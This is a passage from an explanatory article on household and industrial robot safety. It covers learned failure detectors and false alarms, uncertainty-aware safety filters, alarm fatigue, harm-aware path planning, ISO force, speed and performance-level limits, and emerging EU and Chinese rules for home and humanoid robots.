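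| Response | Door handle: attempts | Door handle: successes | Bowl: attempts | Bowl: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 48 | 3 | 37 | 3 |
| Small movement | 45 | 3 | 31 | 2 |
| Reset | 42 | 9 | 29 | 7 |

Resetting succeeded most often, but a longer pause might have worked as well. Most disturbances at the bowl outlasted the 4 to 5 second pause, but they had often ended by the time the arm reset.

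Many of the attempts were unnecessary. On 467 labelled images from the door task, the detector caught 82.3% of the anomalous images, and 73.8% of its alarms were correct. That implies about 28 false alarms in 371 normal images. The detector checks 15 images a second, so it would raise about one false alarm every second if they were evenly spread, but many came from images blurred while the arm was moving.

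Most of the failed trials at the door happened instead because the detector missed an anomaly and the gripper then hit the handle. Hitting the handle is harmless, but the experimenters had been putting their hands in front of it, so the gripper could have hit a hand.

None of the three responses accounts for where people are. The researchers kept the random movement small to avoid collisions, but even a 2 cm movement could tip a loosely held mug. A reset moves the arm across its workspace with whatever it is holding.

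### Steering away before the failure

A safety filter acts before anything has gone wrong. It checks each movement the policy proposes and replaces any that would make failure unavoidable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter that works from camera images.

A world model condenses the images into a list of numbers *z* and predicts how *z* will change after each possible movement. A classifier gives every situation a safety margin ℓ(*z*), which is negative if the robot has failed, for example by spilling something or toppling a stack. The filter then calculates how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as well as it can from now on. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, this value is

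*V*(*z*) = the smaller of ℓ(*z*) and the best *V*(next *z*) that any movement can reach.

Suppose an arm carrying a mug has a margin of 0.8 (all numbers here are invented). Continuing at full speed leads to a situation with a value of −0.2, and slowing down leads to one with a value of 0.5. The current value is then 0.5, so the robot can still avoid a spill. If the policy proposes full speed, the filter makes the arm slow down instead, because −0.2 is below the filter's minimum of 0.1.

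The calculation is only as good as the world model's predictions. In a simulated driving example, the training data never showed the car entering a forbidden rectangle, and the model predicted that a car there would jump to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car enter the rectangle.

Seo and colleagues therefore train several networks to make the same prediction and measure their disagreement *u*, leaving out the part that comes from ordinary randomness. If *u* exceeds a threshold ε, the filter counts the situation as a failure whatever the classifier's output. The new margin is

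the smaller of ℓ(*z*) and κ · (ε − *u*),

where κ is a positive constant. With ℓ = 0.6, κ = 1, ε = 1.5 and *u* = 2, the margin is −0.5. This is anomaly detection applied to the robot's predictions, so it can work before the arm has moved. Conformal prediction sets ε from familiar data, so once again it limits only false alarms.

The researchers tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each row of the table covers 1,000 starting conditions.

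| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Movements replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Anything unlike successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
| Known failures and uncertain predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| The same, with ordinary randomness left in *u* | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

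A filter trained only on successes prevented about as many failures as one trained on known failures. A version trained on both that also avoided uncertain predictions worked better than either. According to the paper, this version had the lowest failure rate, but the version in the last row failed slightly less often. That last version left the task unfinished in 28% of runs, but it could be the better choice if the robot is holding something dangerous and can wait safely.

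They also had a person steer a real arm in a game of Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower. The filter allowed the careful tilting the game requires but intervened in erratic movements. When the researchers replayed 50 recorded sequences that had toppled the tower, fewer toppled it with the new filter than with the older one, which avoids only known failures.

The filter doesn't guarantee that the robot won't fail. It assumes that the robot starts in a safe and familiar situation and that no unknown disturbance or visual distraction follows, which is hard to ensure in a living room. Seo and colleagues conclude that the robot still needs a separate failure monitor. The filter also avoids only harms that somebody has labelled or that make its predictions uncertain. If the labels cover only toppled blocks, it may steer a block away from the floor and into someone's hand.

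### People who stop responding

When a robot relies on a person to respond to its alarms, frequent false alarms can make even an accurate detector ineffective. In a 1995 experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most participants responded to about the same share of alarms as were true. If one alarm in seven was true, they would respond to roughly one in seven.

Hospitals have the same problem. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, warned that 85 to 99% of alarms from medical devices required no clinical action. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related events over three and a half years, 80 of them deaths. The causes included alarms that staff had turned off.

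In the earlier example of a robot that failed in 1% of its tasks, the detector caught 80% of failures, but only about 14% of its alarms were correct. If the owner responded to 14% of alarms, only about 11% of failures (0.80 × 0.14) would get a response. A household with one robot may do better than hospital staff, who hear many devices at once, but the robot's owner can also learn to press "continue" without looking.

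An automatic stop doesn't depend on anyone's attention, and a graded response makes false alarms less disruptive. The robot could slow down when the anomaly score is slightly high, stop when it is very high, and call someone only if the problem persists. A second of slow movement is unlikely to annoy anyone, so the designer can set a much more sensitive threshold for slowing down than for calling.

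### Planning for failures that nobody detects

Robots can also choose their movements so that an undetected failure does little harm. *Failing Gracefully* assumes that some failures are inevitable and undetectable, and includes their consequences in the robot's choice of path. The planner looks for the path with the lowest total of

movement cost + *w* · (chance of harm if the robot fails × severity),

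where the second term adds up the risk to everything nearby at every step, and *w* sets how much safety counts. A robot carrying a bottle of hot water down a hallway would hold it on the side away from a person, even if there was no risk of a collision.

The paper estimates the chance that a dropped object causes harm by taking the area where it overlaps whatever is below it, divided by the area of the smaller one. If a mug covers 100 square centimetres seen from above and 40 of those are over someone's leg, the estimate is 0.4. With a severity of 10, that adds 4 to the cost.

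The researchers compared four paths for a simulated arm carrying an object over a table of fragile items. They ran each path 60 times, with a 25% chance each time that the arm would drop the object.

| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total at *w* = 1 | Average harm in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.4 |
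| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

Path 2 has the lowest total, so a planner using these weights would choose the path that did the most harm. With *w* above about 1.2, it would choose path 3, which requires 6% more movement and did one fourteenth as much harm as path 2. The method's predictions were poor. It rated path 1 slightly safer than path 3, but path 1 did eight times as much harm. With only about 15 drops per path, some of that difference may be chance. The method also requires the robot to know what everything around it is and how easily it could be hurt or broken.

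### Protections that ignore the task

Industrial safety relies mainly on limits that work in the same way whether the task is succeeding or failing. Hoffmann (2024), in *Humanoid robots*, a university lecture, lists four ways for people and robots to share a space:

- **Safety-rated monitored stop:** the robot halts when a person enters its area, and a safety circuit checks that it stays still.
- **Hand-guiding:** the robot moves only while a person leads it by hand.
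- **Speed and separation monitoring:** the robot slows or stops before a person comes too close.
- **Power and force limiting:** the robot may touch people, but too weakly to injure them.

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016, gave detailed rules for these methods, and Part 2 of ISO 10218 incorporated them in its 2025 edition.

Separation monitoring uses the same kind of time budget as failure detection. The robot must keep a distance of at least

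person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + a safety allowance.

In the earlier example, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.2 seconds to brake, over a distance of 5 cm. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the specification's default of 1.6 metres per second applies. Before the arm stops, the person could cover 48 cm and the arm 10 cm, so the minimum distance is 58 cm plus the allowance. A robot can't hand anyone a mug from that far away, so it has to rely on force limits for the last part of the task.

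ISO/TS 15066 limits the force a robot may apply to each part of the body. A steady squeeze may reach 140 newtons on the hand, 110 on the abdomen and 65 on the face. A brief impact may reach twice the steady limit on most parts, though not on the head or face. Separate limits apply to pressure, because the same force hurts more on a smaller area. The pressure limits are based on the pressures at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain, so they may not protect a small child or a frail person.

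A simple model turns a force limit into a speed limit. It treats the body part as a spring of stiffness *k* that absorbs all the energy of the collision:

½ · μ · *v*² = *F*² / (2*k*), so *v* = *F* / √(μ*k*).

Here μ combines the masses of the person and the robot through 1/μ = 1/*m*(person) + 1/*m*(robot). For the chest, the specification gives a force limit of 280 newtons for brief contact, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kg. If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass of 10 kg, μ is 8 kg and the maximum permitted speed is 0.63 metres per second. If the effective mass is 30 kg, the maximum falls to 0.43 metres per second.

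These limits assume that the robot controls its own speed. At the limit for the chest, the energy *F*²/(2*k*) is about 1.6 joules. If a 30 kg humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by half a metre, it releases about 147 joules, more than 90 times as much. Not all of that energy would go into a person underneath, but a force limit in the arm's controller would not protect them.

### What a safety function has to show

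A speed limit protects people only if the circuit that enforces it works. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, grades such circuits from performance level a to e. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 normally required level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and a design in which no single fault disables the protection. The 2025 edition specifies levels for individual safety functions. Engineers reach these levels with duplicate circuits that check each other, components with known failure rates, and self-tests, whose diagnostic coverage is used to calculate the level.

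A learned failure detector is far from this standard. Showing that it has fewer than one dangerous miss per million hours would take 3 million hours without one, by the same 3/*N* limit as for injuries. A thousand robots working three hours a day would need about 2.7 years to complete those hours, and a new version of the policy could invalidate the result. Current detectors would fail this test much sooner. IEC 61508's weakest level, for functions needed no more than once a year, allows at most one failure in ten demands. The guarantees that Podolinsky and colleagues could usually certify allowed 65 misses in a hundred.

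More testing would not fully solve the problem, because a detector's misses, like a policy's errors, are systematic. The standards require developers to specify what each part of the software must do and check that it does it, but a neural network's weights have no such specification. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in any function above its lowest safety integrity level.

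Engineers normally assess a robot's risk as if it had no learned failure detector. Adding one may prevent spills and broken mugs that force limits don't prevent, but the robot has to be acceptably safe without it.

### Knives and boiling water

Force limits give little protection from a sharp object. A knife edge 1 cm long and 0.1 mm wide has an area of 0.01 square centimetres, so a push of only 10 newtons produces a pressure of 1,000 newtons per square centimetre. The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 are between about 110 and 300. A robot holding a knife could therefore cut a person's hand badly while staying within the 140-newton force limit for the hand. The robot would have to shield the blade or keep away from people while carrying it.

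Force and pressure don't measure the danger from boiling water, but some existing safety functions are more relevant. Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer, sells arms with a safety-rated limit on the direction in which the tool may point. This limit could stop an arm from tipping a firmly held mug, but it wouldn't help if the mug rotated between the gripper's fingers. A lid would help in both cases, and it needs neither software nor a safety rating. Leaving hot drinks to people, as NEO's reported restriction does, removes the risk that the robot will spill them.

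### The rules in December 2026

Most of these protections have a legal or formal basis in factories, but much less of one in homes. ISO 10218-1 covers only industrial robots and excludes household products and service robots in places open to the public.

The planned standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, has a similar gap. It was still a committee draft in mid-2026. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* records that work on a European version began in January 2026. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids. For robots outside industry, it refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots.

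The European Union's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027 and covers machines for homes as well as factories. An independent body must assess any safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A maker could therefore need outside approval for a learned failure detector relied on to protect people, but would not need it for one added only to improve performance. It is debatable whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as "evolving".

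China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) illustrates them with a robot that picks up a cup of water and hands it to a seated person two metres away. The recommended top speed near people is 0.5 metres per second, about half an adult's strolling pace. That speed is slow enough under the contact model above for an effective mass of 10 kg hitting the chest, but slightly too fast for 30 kg.

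The same standards call for a success rate of at least 90% when one arm grasps rigid objects and at least 85% when it grasps soft or fragile ones. A robot could meet these rates and still fail to grasp the cup one time in ten. The newspaper calls the speed limit a safety red line, but the financial news report *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准，首批6项已发布并将于2027年4月1日起实施* (金融界, 2026) notes that the standards for motion control and manipulation are voluntary.

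Binding rules are at an earlier stage. On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry announced plans for mandatory humanoid robot standards, including ones on mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). It is taking comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to draft them.
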